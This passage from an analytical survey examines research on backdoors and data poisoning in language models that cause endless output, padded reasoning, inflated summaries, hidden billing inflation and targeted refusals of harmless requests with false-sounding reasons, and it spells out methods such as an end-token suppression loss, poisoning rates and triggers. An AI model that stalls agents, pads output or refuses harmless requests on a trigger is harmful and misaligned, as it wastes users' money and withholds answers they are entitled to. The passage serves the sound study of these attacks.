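The probability of stopping also depends on what the model has already written. Zhang, Wang and colleagues review research showing that once a model has repeated a passage, the probability of repeating it again rises quickly. Part of the cause seems to be induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely. Middle layers of the network detect a repeated pattern, and later layers strengthen the copying. Some researchers also think models fall back on repetition when no continuation is clearly plausible.

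A model that starts repeating a sentence can fail to stop even when nobody has interfered with EOS. The probabilities of all tokens add up to one, so if the next token of the repeated sentence has a probability of 99.9%, EOS can have at most 0.1%.

Very little training data is enough to produce this effect. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes a synthetic task in which 0.1% of the training data consisted of added examples that always return to the starting point. These examples hardly changed the model's behaviour early in an output. But as a loop went on, the probability of another round rose towards 1, whereas it stayed roughly constant in a model trained without them.

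A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that 0.1% of examples loop forever and that the rest return to the start half of the time. An ordinary example then has about a 0.1% chance of returning ten times in a row. After ten returns, an example is therefore about equally likely to be ordinary or looping, and a model that has learned these frequencies should give another return a probability of about 75%. After twenty returns, that probability is above 99.9%. The paper is about loops in reasoning models rather than attacks, but poisoned data can also be described as a few looping examples among many ordinary ones.

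*Circular Reasoning* (2026) compares 50 reasoning-model outputs that fell into loops with 50 that did not. Repetition tended to follow an impasse in the reasoning. Just before a loop of repeated statements, the model's attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens, shifted sharply towards tokens the model was uncertain about. Loops of repeated numbers started differently, but both kinds soon filled the recent text with repetition, which kept them going.

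Zhang, Wang and colleagues count such loops as unbounded drift, which length alone does not distinguish from overthinking. An output that repeats the same farewell for 500 tokens is drift, whereas a 5,000-token answer that works steadily through a question is overthinking. When an output begins as one and turns into the other, the survey classifies it by what mainly prolongs it.

### One long example among ten

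Gao and colleagues blamed the length of the fine-tuning data for the short answers to their 125 requests for very long output, but the detailed results are less uniform than the averages. When asked to count through 1,000 numbers or more, GPT-4o stopped after fewer than 90 tokens on average, while GPT-3.5, another of the seven models tested, ran to its limit of 4,096 tokens whenever it received a plain request to count 2,000 numbers or more. Some of the other models' short answers were probably refusals or abbreviations rather than signs of a limit on length.

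To remove the limit, Gao and colleagues put a very long example into the fine-tuning data. They uploaded ten examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the minimum it accepted. Nine were ordinary, and the tenth paired a request to repeat something many times with an answer that did so up to the maximum output length. Five passes of training over the set cost less than a dollar. They then gave the model 100 other requests for repetition.

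GPT-4o fine-tuned on ten ordinary examples answered such requests with an average of 489 tokens. With the poisoned example in the set, every answer ran to the maximum of 16,384 tokens. GPT-4o mini's average rose from 584 tokens to the same maximum. On ordinary questions, the poisoned GPT-4o scored the same for quality as before, 9.4 and 9.3 out of 10 on two test sets, and its answers were about as long.

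It is doubtful whether this is a backdoor. The test prompts called for a character or short string to be repeated between 13,386 and 16,833 times. Even at one token per repetition, following these instructions would have taken at least 13,386 tokens, or 82% of the 16,384-token maximum. Most of the increase from 489 to 16,384 tokens therefore comes from the model doing what the user asked, which it had previously done only in part.

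The poisoned model repeated whatever text the request named, but it always continued to the maximum length, regardless of the number of repetitions requested. If this also happens with small numbers, so that a request for ten repetitions produces sixteen thousand tokens, the model is plainly malfunctioning. A request to repeat something would then work as a trigger, although a very conspicuous one. In Gao and colleagues' scenario, the attackers send these requests themselves once other people have started to use the model. An honest user would seldom send one, and a tester who did would notice the fault immediately. The attack removes a learned limit on one kind of request, so it is closer to removing a safeguard than to planting a hidden trigger.

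The experiment also qualifies the researchers' explanation. When they made the poisoned example longer, the model's repetitions became longer too, but its answers to requests for counting, articles and source code did not change. If the longest answer in the fine-tuning data determined a single limit for all output, one long example should have raised the limit for everything. The model apparently learned only that repetitions do not end early.

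The content of the long training example strongly affected how long the output ran. In tests on GPT-4o mini, an example of counting worked when the researchers repeated the exact request from the training data, but it sometimes failed when they changed the numbers. Even with the exact requests from training, an example of a long article produced only 1,433 tokens on average, a sequence that grows by a fixed rule produced 396, and source code produced 157. With three or five poisoned examples out of ten, the growing sequences and the counting also reached the maximum, but articles and code still did not. Text that follows a simple rule always has an obvious next token, while an article needs new material and has many points at which it could reasonably end.

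### Suppressing the end token

Gao and colleagues built the model publisher's attack, which uses a hidden trigger, by fine-tuning four open models on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with answers. In 1% of the examples, they added a short everyday phrase to the instruction as the trigger and altered the answer. They then tested the models on two sets of ordinary instructions, with and without the phrase, and allowed up to 16,384 tokens per answer.

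The simplest alteration was to keep the correct answer and delete the EOS token after it. This had no effect in three of the four models. LLaMA-2-7B wrote 135 tokens when the trigger was present, the same as a clean model. A likely reason is that the poisoned examples end after the last word and so don't train the model to produce anything in place of EOS, while all the clean examples and the model's earlier training still teach it to produce EOS after a finished answer.

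Replacing the answer with the start of a regular pattern, such as a repeated letter or a count up from zero, again without EOS, was more effective. With the repeated letter, LLaMA-2-7B wrote about 4,500 tokens when triggered. The patterns in the training data could be very short, and extending them beyond 5 tokens for repetition or 20 for counting brought no further benefit. A pattern of a few tokens thus led to thousands of tokens of output, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the longest fine-tuning answers limit output length. The limit seems to depend on where a model has learned to predict EOS, and these patterns contain no place where it belongs.

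The strongest method changes the training objective. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a quantity called the loss, which normally measures how improbable the model finds the next token of each example. For the poisoned examples, Gao and colleagues added a term that is small when EOS is improbable. If an answer has K tokens and qᵢ is the probability that the model gives to EOS at position i, this EOS suppression loss is the average of the logarithms:

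L₁ = (1/K) × (log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log q_K)

The complete loss for a poisoned example combines it with the ordinary loss L₂:

L_DoS = λ × L₁ + L₂

The weight λ on the suppression term was normally 1. Clean examples use only the ordinary loss, so the model learns to suppress EOS only when the trigger is present. The average covers every position in the answer because the researchers could not predict where the model would otherwise stop. The logarithm means that the loss still rewards further reductions when EOS is already rare. Lowering its probability from 1% to 0.1% reduces the logarithm by 2.3, and so does lowering it from 0.1% to 0.01%.

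The table gives the average number of tokens that Gao and colleagues' models generated in response to triggered instructions from one of the two test sets. Results on the other set were similar.

| Training | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 135 | 117 | 153 | 125 |
| Normal answer, EOS deleted | 135 | 107 | 152 | 2,843 |
| Repeated pattern, EOS deleted | 4,485 | 4,276 | 8,349 | 9,636 |
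| Growing sequence, EOS deleted | 4,533 | 3,024 | 5,080 | 8,500 |
| Counting, EOS deleted | 3,913 | 4,383 | 5,172 | 9,247 |
| EOS suppression loss | 16,384 | 13,658 | 15,566 | 16,384 |

With the suppression loss, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B reached the cap on every instruction. The averages for the other two models are harder to interpret. If each answer either had a normal length or ran to the cap, about 83% of LLaMA-2-13B's answers and 95% of LLaMA-3-8B's would have reached it. After training on repeated patterns, LLaMA-2-7B averaged 4,485 tokens, which could mean that all its answers were about that long, or that a little over a quarter reached the cap and the rest were normal. An average length cannot show which of these failures an operator would face.

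Without the trigger, the backdoored models answered nearly as well as clean ones. GPT-4 rated the backdoored LLaMA-2-7B's answers 5.7 out of 10 on one test set, the same as the clean model's, and 4.9 on the other, where the clean model scored 5.1. The suppression still slightly affected untriggered answers, which grew from 93 to 127 tokens on the second set.

Gao and colleagues removed the components of the attack on LLaMA-2-7B one at a time. Without the suppression term, triggered answers had a normal length of 135 tokens. With the suppression term but with EOS left in the poisoned examples, they still averaged 14,824 tokens, even though the ordinary loss was now training the model to emit EOS. When they dropped the ordinary loss from the poisoned examples, triggered answers reached the cap, but untriggered answers doubled in length to 269 tokens and their quality fell. The suppression term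 therefore produces the long output, deleting EOS completes the effect, and the ordinary loss helps confine it to triggered inputs.

The suppression needs only a small weight, λ. At 0.001 the trigger had no effect, at 0.01 the answers averaged 13,580 tokens, and at 0.1 they all reached the cap. Cheng and colleagues' attack on speech models also depended on lowering EOS scores. When they removed the term that does this, the share of recordings that drove the model to its cap fell from 84% to 12%, while removing their expected-length term reduced it only to 79%.

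The method also needs few poisoned examples. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the suppression loss still made every triggered answer from LLaMA-2-7B run to the cap. At that rate, repeated patterns produced 3,887 tokens, while counting produced only 539. Raising the rate to 10% did not make the suppression loss more effective, and it made the backdoor easier to notice because untriggered answers then averaged 392 tokens, about three times the normal length. Moving the trigger to the start of the instruction, or replacing it with a few meaningless letters, made little difference.

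### Agents that get stuck

An agent can stop doing useful work even when its model ends each message normally. Gao and colleagues showed this with agents that write programs, operate a computer or shop online. When triggered, the backdoored programming agent writes a short program that runs forever. The operating-system agent issues a command that makes the computer wait, for almost 28 hours in the published example. In both cases the model writes very few tokens and emits EOS as usual, so checking output length would not detect the attack.

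Besides backdooring the model, an attacker targeting the shopping agent must list a product whose purchase button doesn't work. When the trigger appears, the agent chooses that product and repeatedly tries to buy it. In the published training example, the trigger is on the shop's page rather than in the customer's request, so an attacker who can list products could deliver it to honest users without persuading them to type an odd phrase.

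At a poisoning rate of 1%, programming agents based on LLaMA-2 produced the endless program in all triggered tests. Without the trigger, the 7-billion-parameter version solved 19.1% of the tasks on one benchmark at the first attempt, compared with 19.2% for a clean model. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attack's success rate fell to 22.6% on that benchmark but was still 97.8% on another. Whether a given number of poisoned examples appears to be enough evidently depends on the tasks in the test.

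For the other two kinds of agent, the researchers poisoned 20% of the data, a rate they attributed to the training examples having several turns of conversation. The operating-system agents carried out the harmful command in 90% of triggered tests with a 7-billion-parameter model and 100% with a 13-billion-parameter one. The shopping agents chose the broken product in 97.2% of triggered tests with the smaller model and 100% with the larger. When the researchers poisoned 5% of the data, the attack's success rate on the larger model fell to 80% for the operating-system agents and 75% for the shopping agents. Supplying a fifth of a large dataset would be difficult for a data contributor but not for a publisher who assembles the whole dataset.

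These figures probably come from small tests, because the shopping results of 75.0%, 83.3% and 97.2% all correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 36. The success rate measures whether the agent took the step the attacker wanted, not how long it then stayed stuck. A program that runs forever does little harm if the surrounding system stops every program after thirty seconds. A careful reader would notice the operating-system backdoor, because in the published training example, before issuing the command, the agent writes that it has detected the trigger.

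### Flipping bits in the weights

*BitHydra* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lowers the probability of EOS without training by changing one to four bits in the memory that holds a model's weights. The attacker knows the weights and rents computing time on the same physical server as the victim. To change the bits, the attacker uses Rowhammer, a technique that reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip.

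The attack targets the last step of the computation, where the model scores each possible next token. The model multiplies its hidden state, an internal list of numbers, entry by entry with a token's list of weights and adds up the products to get that token's score. The scores determine the probabilities. Yan and colleagues alter only the weights for the end-of-sequence (EOS) token. The scores of all other tokens and the ratios between their probabilities stay the same, so the model's choice of words is unaffected until the point where it should have stopped.

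One bit can be enough because of how computers store these weights. In the common 8-bit format, the leading bit stands for −128. The number 5 is stored as 00000101, and flipping its leading bit turns it into −123. If the matching entry of the hidden state is usually large and positive, this change lowers the EOS score at almost every step. To find suitable bits, Yan and colleagues minimise the sum of the EOS probabilities over an answer. This sum depends mostly on the few places where the model was about to stop, unlike the average of logarithms in Gao and colleagues' loss.

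Across ten models with 1.5 to 16 billion parameters, 90% to 100% of answers reached a cap of 2,048 tokens. Llama-3-8B's answers had averaged 260 tokens, but after one bit was flipped, its answers to all 100 test instructions reached the cap. The researchers had used only four instructions to find that bit. The cap was one eighth of the one Gao and colleagues used, so these results are weaker evidence that the output would never end.

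The attack on Llama-3-8B was less reliable at a high sampling temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random. It always succeeded at low temperatures, but at a temperature of 1.0 only 71% of answers reached the cap. The program divides all token scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. If EOS scores 5 below the leading token, it is about 150 times less likely than that token at a temperature of 1.0 and about 22,000 times less likely at 0.5. Gao and colleagues used 0.5 by default, so their backdoors might be somewhat less reliable in services that sample more randomly.

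BitHydra's outputs illustrate what a model writes after it loses the ability to stop, though BitHydra is not a backdoor, since it has no trigger and affects every user. Yan and colleagues describe four patterns. Some models repeat their sentences, while others keep adding good wishes and farewells. A request for a list can produce an endless one, such as a list of countries that repeats the same names. The model may also invent new questions and answer them, producing text that is fluent and even informative but unrelated to the request.

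Yan and colleagues warn that such output can disclose hidden system instructions. Their published example is weak evidence. It contains a generic statement that the model is a helpful assistant, followed by an unrelated exam question, and both could come from training data rather than the service's instructions.

### Newer models and services

The poisoning results above come from models released in 2023 and 2024. It is not known whether a fine-tuning service in 2026 would accept an example made of thousands of repetitions, or whether a current model would react as GPT-4o did. A service could reject such an example with a very simple filter. The suppression loss, by contrast, requires control of the training procedure, and improvements to commercial services would not stop someone who trains an open model privately.

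The effect is less striking in models whose ordinary answers are already long. One of Yan and colleagues' ten models, a small one trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, averaged 1,117 tokens before the attack, compared with 206 to 385 for the others. Because output was capped at 2,048 tokens, the attack could not double that length. Reasoning models also fall into loops without being attacked, so comparison with a clean model is especially important.

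Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that recent agents with direct access to a computer, such as OpenClaw, may start background processes that have no clear end and keep using the server for a long time. This can happen without an attacker planting an endless program, but a backdoor would let an attacker control when it happens.

Li and colleagues ran the most recent poisoning experiment on newer open models, using Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3. Their length backdoor produces summaries that still end normally, so the experiment does not show whether a backdoor can make these models generate text without stopping.

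## Answers and reasoning made needlessly long

A length backdoor makes a model write a longer answer, or more reasoning before the answer, than the task needs. The model can still stop, unlike one with an endless-output backdoor. Its output stays on task and the answer is often correct, so a test that only marks answers right or wrong will miss the backdoor.

The two kinds are easy to confuse in averages. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, lengthened the answers of four open models in five ways, from a hidden instruction to fine-tuning. Each time, the probability of EOS, averaged over all the steps of an answer, fell sharply, and they concluded that all five methods weaken the model's tendency to stop. But this average falls with length even if nothing about stopping has changed. Suppose a model gives EOS a probability of 1 once its answer is complete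 and 0 before that. For an answer of T tokens, the average over the T + 1 steps is

average EOS probability = 1 / (T + 1)

This is 10% for a nine-token answer and 1% for a 99-token answer. Whether the answers end is better evidence. In the main test, only 131 of 10,000 lengthened answers reached the 4,096-token limit, so nearly all stopped normally.

### Why reasoning models offer more room

A user who asks for one sentence and gets a page-long answer will notice. Excessive reasoning is harder to spot because users seldom specify how long a model should reason, and the length varies with the difficulty of the question. Reasoning also normally includes second thoughts and repeated checks, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues note that clean reasoning models can write at length even about a sum like 2 + 3.

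Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Token Inflation* that OpenAI showed users only a short summary of the reasoning from its o1 and o3 models but billed them for all of it. The reasoning can therefore grow tenfold while the visible answer stays the same.

### Extra checks on demand

Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *BadReasoner*, built a backdoor that makes a model reason at greater length each time the attacker repeats the trigger, a word that programmers use to mark unfinished work. In their scenario, the attacker publishes the model, a developer builds a service on it, and the attacker sends questions containing the trigger to use up the service's computing time.

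To make the poisoned examples, the researchers gave another language model a problem with correct reasoning and told it to add an exact number of checking steps, such as a recalculation or a second method. The number of added steps matched the number of trigger words, either one or two, and the final answer was the same in both cases. They then fine-tuned five reasoning models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on 100 examples with one trigger word, 100 with two, and 100 clean ones.

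The table shows how the backdoored models did on 100 questions from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

| Model | Tokens with 0, 1 and 2 triggers | Accuracy with 0, 1 and 2 triggers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 254, 704, 859 | 45%, 61%, 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 236, 778, 898 | 42%, 72%, 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 243, 680, 871 | 46%, 69%, 76% |
| Marco-o1 | 261, 756, 892 | 32%, 64%, 61% |
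| QwQ-32B | 269, 759, 891 | 49%, 78%, 78% |

As a control, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the models on the unpoisoned versions of the same examples. With two triggers, these copies wrote 226 to 287 tokens, so the trigger word had little effect of its own. Across MATH-500 and two other test sets, one trigger made the poisoned models' output 2.2 to 4.4 times as long as the control's, and two triggers made it 2.9 to 5.8 times as long.

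The second trigger always added fewer tokens than the first. For DeepSeek-R1-32B in the table, the first added 437 tokens and the second 191. Another model had rewritten all the poisoned examples, so perhaps any trigger also makes the trained model write the ordinary part of its reasoning more fully. Still, the models learned more than two fixed responses, since after training on one, two and three triggers, they wrote even more when given four.

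Accuracy mostly rose with the trigger. When given two triggers, the control models answered 28% to 50% of MATH-500 questions correctly, and the backdoored models answered 61% to 78% correctly. Yi and colleagues suggest that the extra checking helps. The trigger may also have restored some of the reasoning that fine-tuning on short examples had removed, in which case much of the additional reasoning was useful. Most of the original reasoning in the training examples was under 500 tokens long, and after fine-tuning on it the control models averaged between about 50 and 290 tokens, whereas Yi and colleagues describe reasoning models as writing thousands.

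The ratios are also less alarming than they look because the baseline is short. On a test set of mostly everyday reasoning questions, a more than fivefold increase meant about 280 tokens instead of 50. The experiment does not show whether the same method could multiply the length of reasoning that already runs to thousands of tokens.

Poisoned examples made up two thirds of the training data, a share that only a model publisher could easily arrange. In a smaller test with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 20 examples for each strength were enough to make two triggers produce longer output than one, but 40 of the 140 examples were still poisoned.

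Yi and colleagues also told the models to be as concise as possible. With two triggers, the output was still 2.4 to 2.8 times as long as with none, so they concluded that the backdoor overrides such instructions. But the instruction seems to have had little effect even without triggers, because untriggered outputs were about as long as they were on school arithmetic problems without the instruction. An instruction that shortened untriggered outputs would be a harder test.

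### A long preamble before the reasoning

*BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) achieved much larger increases by adding text that does no checking. The attacker controls part of the fine-tuning data and inserts the same long passage before the original reasoning in each poisoned example. The passage sounds like mathematical thinking, with remarks on structure, assumptions and consistency, but contains no concrete step towards a solution.

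GPT-4o wrote the passage over several rounds. In each round it produced eight candidates, a language model scored them for fluency and similarity to real reasoning, and the best three served as examples for the next round. The trigger is a request to check the reasoning, worded so ornately that few users would type it by accident.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned six reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 500 examples, 30% of them poisoned. They tried passages with a target length of 20,000 or 40,000. The paper gives the unit as words, characters and tokens in different places, but only characters fit its training limit of 16,384 tokens. At about four characters per token, the shorter passage would be about 5,000 tokens long.

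With the shorter passage, triggered reasoning was 7 to 12 times as long as clean reasoning on MATH-500 and 30 to 40 times as long on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. With the longer one, the increases were 11 to 18 times and 51 to 64 times. Liu and colleagues think GSM8K invites more open-ended reasoning. A simpler explanation is that a passage of fixed length makes a bigger relative difference to short reasoning. If the passage adds A tokens to reasoning that normally takes L tokens, then

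length ratio = (L + A) / L = 1 + A / L

If A, the number of added tokens, is 5,000, reasoning of 600 tokens becomes 9.3 times as long and reasoning of 130 tokens becomes 39.5 times as long. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's ratios were 9.5 and 40.0. The original lengths (L) are guesses, but they show that the model could produce these results without reasoning differently about the two kinds of problem.

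For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained the same model on examples that repeated the original reasoning several times. Six copies made the output on GSM8K 8.4 times as long, roughly as expected, but nine copies made it 141 times as long and twelve made it 204 times as long. The model evidently repeated the reasoning far more often than its training examples did, probably because long repetition tends to sustain itself. Trying to build a length backdoor can therefore produce something close to an endless-output backdoor.

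The claim that BadThink preserves answers is convincing only for some models. With the longer passage, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models showed no change in accuracy on GSM8K, but the paper lists a change of −82 percentage points for the smallest model and −86 for one of the 7-billion-parameter models. By the paper's formula, a negative number means that accuracy rose. An 86-point rise would mean that the 7-billion-parameter model solved at most 14% of these school problems when clean, which is hard to believe, so the figures more likely show that accuracy collapsed.

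Liu and colleagues also tested only 15 inputs for each model and dataset, and removed outliers and degenerate outputs afterwards. If a trigger made one in ten correct answers wrong, a set of 15 correct answers would still all be correct about a fifth of the time. An unchanged score on so few questions is therefore weak evidence that the attack preserves accuracy.

Liu and colleagues also compared BadThink with OverThink, a 2025 inference-time attack by Kumar and colleagues. OverThink hides a demanding decoy problem, such as a Sudoku puzzle, in text that the model reads along with the user's question. On the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, BadThink made the model's reasoning more than twice the clean median length in 94% of runs, compared with 20% for OverThink. Nearly all the OverThink runs stayed below 3,000 tokens, while BadThink runs often exceeded 10,000.

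This shows how much more reliable an attack can be when the attacker tampers with training, at least compared with this decoy on this model. It does not show that inference-time attacks are generally weak, since the later ReasoningBomb prompts greatly lengthened the reasoning of unaltered models. BadThink's trigger phrase is a request to re-examine the reasoning, which could also lengthen a clean model's output. The published success measure does not account for this, because it compares triggered output only with clean output produced without the trigger. The phrase alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold increase, but it could help a run pass a twofold threshold.

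### Long summaries for short requests

Li and colleagues instead lengthened the visible answer, which users are more likely to notice. They fine-tuned four open models (Qwen3 0.6B and 8B, and Gemma3 1B and 12B) to summarise texts. The clean examples paired requests to summarise a document "tersely" with a short reference summary, and requests to summarise it "verbosely" with a long one. In 2% of the terse examples, the attacker added a trigger, such as the word "seriously", and replaced the short summary with the long one.

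The model had already learned to write long summaries from the clean examples, so it only needed to link the trigger to that behavior. This may be why so few poisoned examples were enough. One of the two datasets, which contains American civil-rights cases, has 1,129 suitable training documents, so 2% is about 23 poisoned examples.

Li and colleagues measure the effect with the inflation rate:

inflation rate = 100% × average length with the tested instruction / average length with the standard terse request

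The inflation rate is a model's average summary length when the trigger is present, divided by its average length for the same documents when asked to be terse. Suppose a model summarises three documents in 20, 30 and 40 tokens when asked to be terse, and in 150, 210 and 240 tokens when the trigger is present. The averages are 30 and 200, so the inflation rate is 667%. A rate of 100% means no change.

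BadThink's length ratio is the average of the ratios for each question, whereas the inflation rate compares total token counts. If one answer grows from 10 tokens to 100 and another stays at 100, the total rises from 110 tokens to 200, so the inflation rate is 182%. BadThink's ratio is 5.5, the average of 10 and 1. Short answers that grow a lot therefore have much more influence on BadThink's figure.

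On the legal cases, the trigger produced summaries 6.2 to 7.3 times as long as terse ones, averaged over 200 documents and ten training runs. On news articles, they were 1.6 to 2.3 times as long. In clean models, the same trigger phrases changed the length by less than 7%. Without the trigger, the backdoored models' terse summaries were 95% to 112% as long as those of clean models, so an ordinary length check would find little.

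The difference between legal cases and news follows from the reference summaries. A model that has learned to give the long version when triggered and the short version otherwise will have an inflation rate close to the ratio of their lengths:

legal cases: 157 tokens / 30 tokens ≈ 523%

news articles: 200 tokens / 65 tokens ≈ 308%

The match is only rough, because the legal results are above this ratio and the news results are below it. Openly asking for detail produces about the same result on legal cases. When Li and colleagues gave clean models words such as "exhaustive" in place of "tersely", the inflation rate on those cases was 553% to 833%.

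The news result suggests that the models only partly learned the trigger. For the smallest Qwen model, the rate with "seriously" was 192%. If its summaries had the same lengths as the references, the trigger may have worked on about 44% of the articles and done nothing on the rest. Alternatively, every triggered summary may have had about 125 tokens, which is between the two reference lengths.

In both datasets, the reference texts limit how much the attacker can gain. The model learns to produce a complete text with an ending, so an attacker who wants summaries fifty times as long would probably have to supply examples of roughly that length. Endless-output backdoors, by contrast, can turn a training pattern of a few tokens into thousands of tokens of output.

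The long summaries were good. For the smallest Qwen model on legal cases, another language model rated triggered summaries 3.88 out of 5 for relevance and 4.36 for consistency with the source. Summaries that the user had requested as long scored 3.91 and 4.34. On news articles, triggered summaries scored somewhat below the requested long ones but above the terse ones. Li and colleagues told the judging model to ignore length, which is reasonable when checking for invented content, but it means the scores don't penalize triggered summaries for being longer than the user asked.

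### Asking for brevity and getting length

Besides neutral triggers such as "seriously", Li and colleagues used a request for brevity as a trigger. The poisoned examples paired "briefly" with a long summary, while the clean ones still paired "tersely" with a short one. After this training, "briefly" produced inflation rates of 679% and 713% on legal cases in the two Qwen models, and synonyms such as "succinctly" and "compactly" also produced long summaries.

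The backdoor causes only part of this increase. In clean models, several of these words also made summaries longer than "tersely" did. Those models had been fine-tuned on only two instructions, so their fine-tuning didn't establish how a third word related to those two. The clean-model control therefore matters more here than with a neutral trigger. Suppose a synonym has an inflation rate of 250% in the clean model and 680% in the poisoned one. The backdoor accounts for only the difference of 430 percentage points, and the poisoned model's summary is 2.7 times as long as the clean model's with the same word.

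This trigger was also unusually easy to plant because every clean request for a short summary in the training data used the word "tersely", so the models never saw "briefly" paired with a short answer during fine-tuning. A general instruction dataset would contain many ordinary requests for brief answers, which would contradict the poisoned examples. Li and colleagues show that a word's effect can spread to its synonyms in a narrow summarising model. It is uncertain whether 2% poison would do the same in an assistant that has already learned to recognise many ways of asking for brevity.

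If it did, a developer who tried only the exact instruction used in training would find nothing wrong. A developer who reworded the instruction would soon get a long answer, and might reasonably conclude that the model is bad at following instructions.

### A provider that profits from length

A company that runs a model and charges by the token could have its own reason to make answers long. Training the model to be wordy on every request would not plant a backdoor, because there is no trigger. Customers can compare its answers with those of other models and decide whether the length is worth paying for.

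Chen and colleagues built a version with a trigger. The provider's server secretly adds a fixed text to the requests it selects, and a fine-tuned model responds with long template material as well as its normal answer. This is a length backdoor by the usual definition, although the user neither types nor sees the trigger. Unlike in the other attacks, the operator is the attacker and only the customer is misled.

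On multiple-choice science questions, the backdoored models averaged 77.3% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for the clean models. However, the language model GPT-5.6 judged only 25% of a sample of the backdoored models' responses to be natural, compared with 98.5% of clean responses. A hidden instruction to explain more made responses more than ten times as long without changing the weights, and 97% of them were still natural, so a dishonest provider has little need for a backdoor.

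The largest increase in the study, 720 times, is so large mainly because the clean answers were very short. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, they cannot have averaged more than six tokens in that case. A model that would normally give little more than the chosen option instead wrote about it at length.

Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed intervention that increases billable output as an attack, even if the provider says it improves quality. They argue that users have a right to decide whether to accept it. An advantage of this test is that nobody has to prove what the provider intended. In these attacks the model generates every token on the bill, whereas *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) examines providers that dishonestly report more tokens than the model used.

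This definition's weakness is that it needs a baseline. When an outsider poisons a model, the baseline is the model the developer would otherwise have had. A provider that designs its own model has no such baseline, because almost every choice of training data and instructions affects length, and providers disclose few of these choices. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the hidden instruction raised average accuracy to 79.8%, so an honest provider might well use it. The definition works better for a reseller that advertises another company's model, since customers can expect the answers that model normally gives.

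Chen and colleagues examined 15 such services, all of which advertised OpenAI models. They sent each question twice, once with an added request for more detail. That request should lengthen a normal answer considerably but have little effect on one that the provider has already inflated. Seven services showed the suspicious pattern, which Chen and colleagues say does not prove deliberate manipulation. None of the four services offering the older GPT-4o mini was among them, so the newer models may respond less to a request for detail. But two services offered the same GPT-5.6 model and only one showed the pattern, so this cannot be the whole explanation if the services ran the models they advertised.

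## Refusing harmless requests on chosen subjects

When a targeted-refusal backdoor is triggered, the model writes a short, polite refusal and stops, so the length, cost and fluency of the response all look normal. The harm is that the user doesn't get an answer the model could have given.

A refusal is targeted if the request is harmless, the model is able to answer it, and the refusal depends on a trigger or a subject. For example, the cooking assistant might explain how to boil an egg to everyone except people who mention the Copper Lantern. If it refuses to explain how to poison a guest's soup, the refusal is not targeted, because the request is harmful. If it cannot process images and won't say whether the steak in a photograph is done, it is honestly reporting a limit. If it refuses a third of all questions regardless of subject, it is over-refusing in general, which clean models also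 do to some extent.

An openly stated restriction can meet all three conditions. If an operator tells an assistant to discuss only food, the assistant will decline harmless tax questions it could have answered. Whether a behaviour that meets the conditions is a backdoor therefore also depends on how it got into the model and who knew about it.

Some backdoors instead remove refusals, so that the trigger makes a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for backdoors in text-generating models, tested both kinds. Targeted refusals were easier to measure. An unmodified Mistral-7B-Instruct already complied with 84% of harmful requests, so the 86% to 94% that backdoored versions reached with the trigger was only a small increase. In the refusal test, the unmodified model scored at most 0.3%, so when a backdoored version scores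 above 90%, the backdoor is almost certainly the cause.

### Refusals that come with a reason

Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, showed how to produce convincing refusals in bulk. Their method, AutoPoison, uses another language model to write the poisoned answers. The attacker takes an ordinary instruction from a public dataset, adds a request to explain why the model cannot answer it, and sends both to GPT-3.5-turbo. The attacker then pairs the reply with the original instruction, without the added request. Anyone who reads the finished dataset sees a normal question followed by a grammatical, relevant refusal.

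The attacker in this scenario can add training data but has no access to the model. Shu and colleagues took 52,000 instructions that GPT-4 had answered and replaced between 1% and 10% of the answers (520 to 5,200) with refusals. They fine-tuned three models from the open OPT family on this data, with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and tested them on about 15,000 instructions that people had written for a different dataset.

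For comparison, they trained other models on a single fixed refusal, in which the assistant apologises and says it lacks the capability to follow the instruction. That sentence stands out in the data. Its average perplexity was 8.3, compared with 3.9 for the original answers, and it scored 0.04 on a measure of how closely an answer relates to its question, compared with 0.62. The AutoPoison refusals had a perplexity of 3.7 and a relevance score of 0.59, so a filter for improbable or irrelevant text would be unlikely to catch them.

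A language model that grades answers is better at detecting the refusals. GPT-4 gave the AutoPoison refusals an average of 4.4 out of 10 and the original answers 8.1. Shu and colleagues argue that the refusals would still blend in because the grades of clean answers vary widely. That is true of a single answer, but the argument is less convincing for a contributor who supplies 520 refusals. The average of that many grades varies very little, so a developer who compared contributors' average grades could see the gap.

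The researchers counted a response as an "informative refusal" if it declined the request and gave a reason. AutoPoison produced such refusals on the new instructions, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model learned to do this fastest. With the fixed sentence, informative refusals became rarer as the poisoning rate rose, because the models increasingly declined without giving a reason. The paper graphs these shares but gives no exact percentages. The attack became stronger when the researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo the role of a cautious assistant while it wrote the poisoned training data.

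The published examples suggest why giving a reason makes a refusal more convincing. When asked which US state is the largest, a poisoned model replied that it had no access to real-time information. When asked how to fix an air conditioner, it replied that it had no access to the device. Both statements are true, but neither is a reason not to answer. Users who have met these limits in other chatbots may well accept the explanation and assume that asking again would fail too. They would be more likely to retry after a refusal that gave no reason. Shu and colleagues consider the refusals convincing to people but report no experiment with users.

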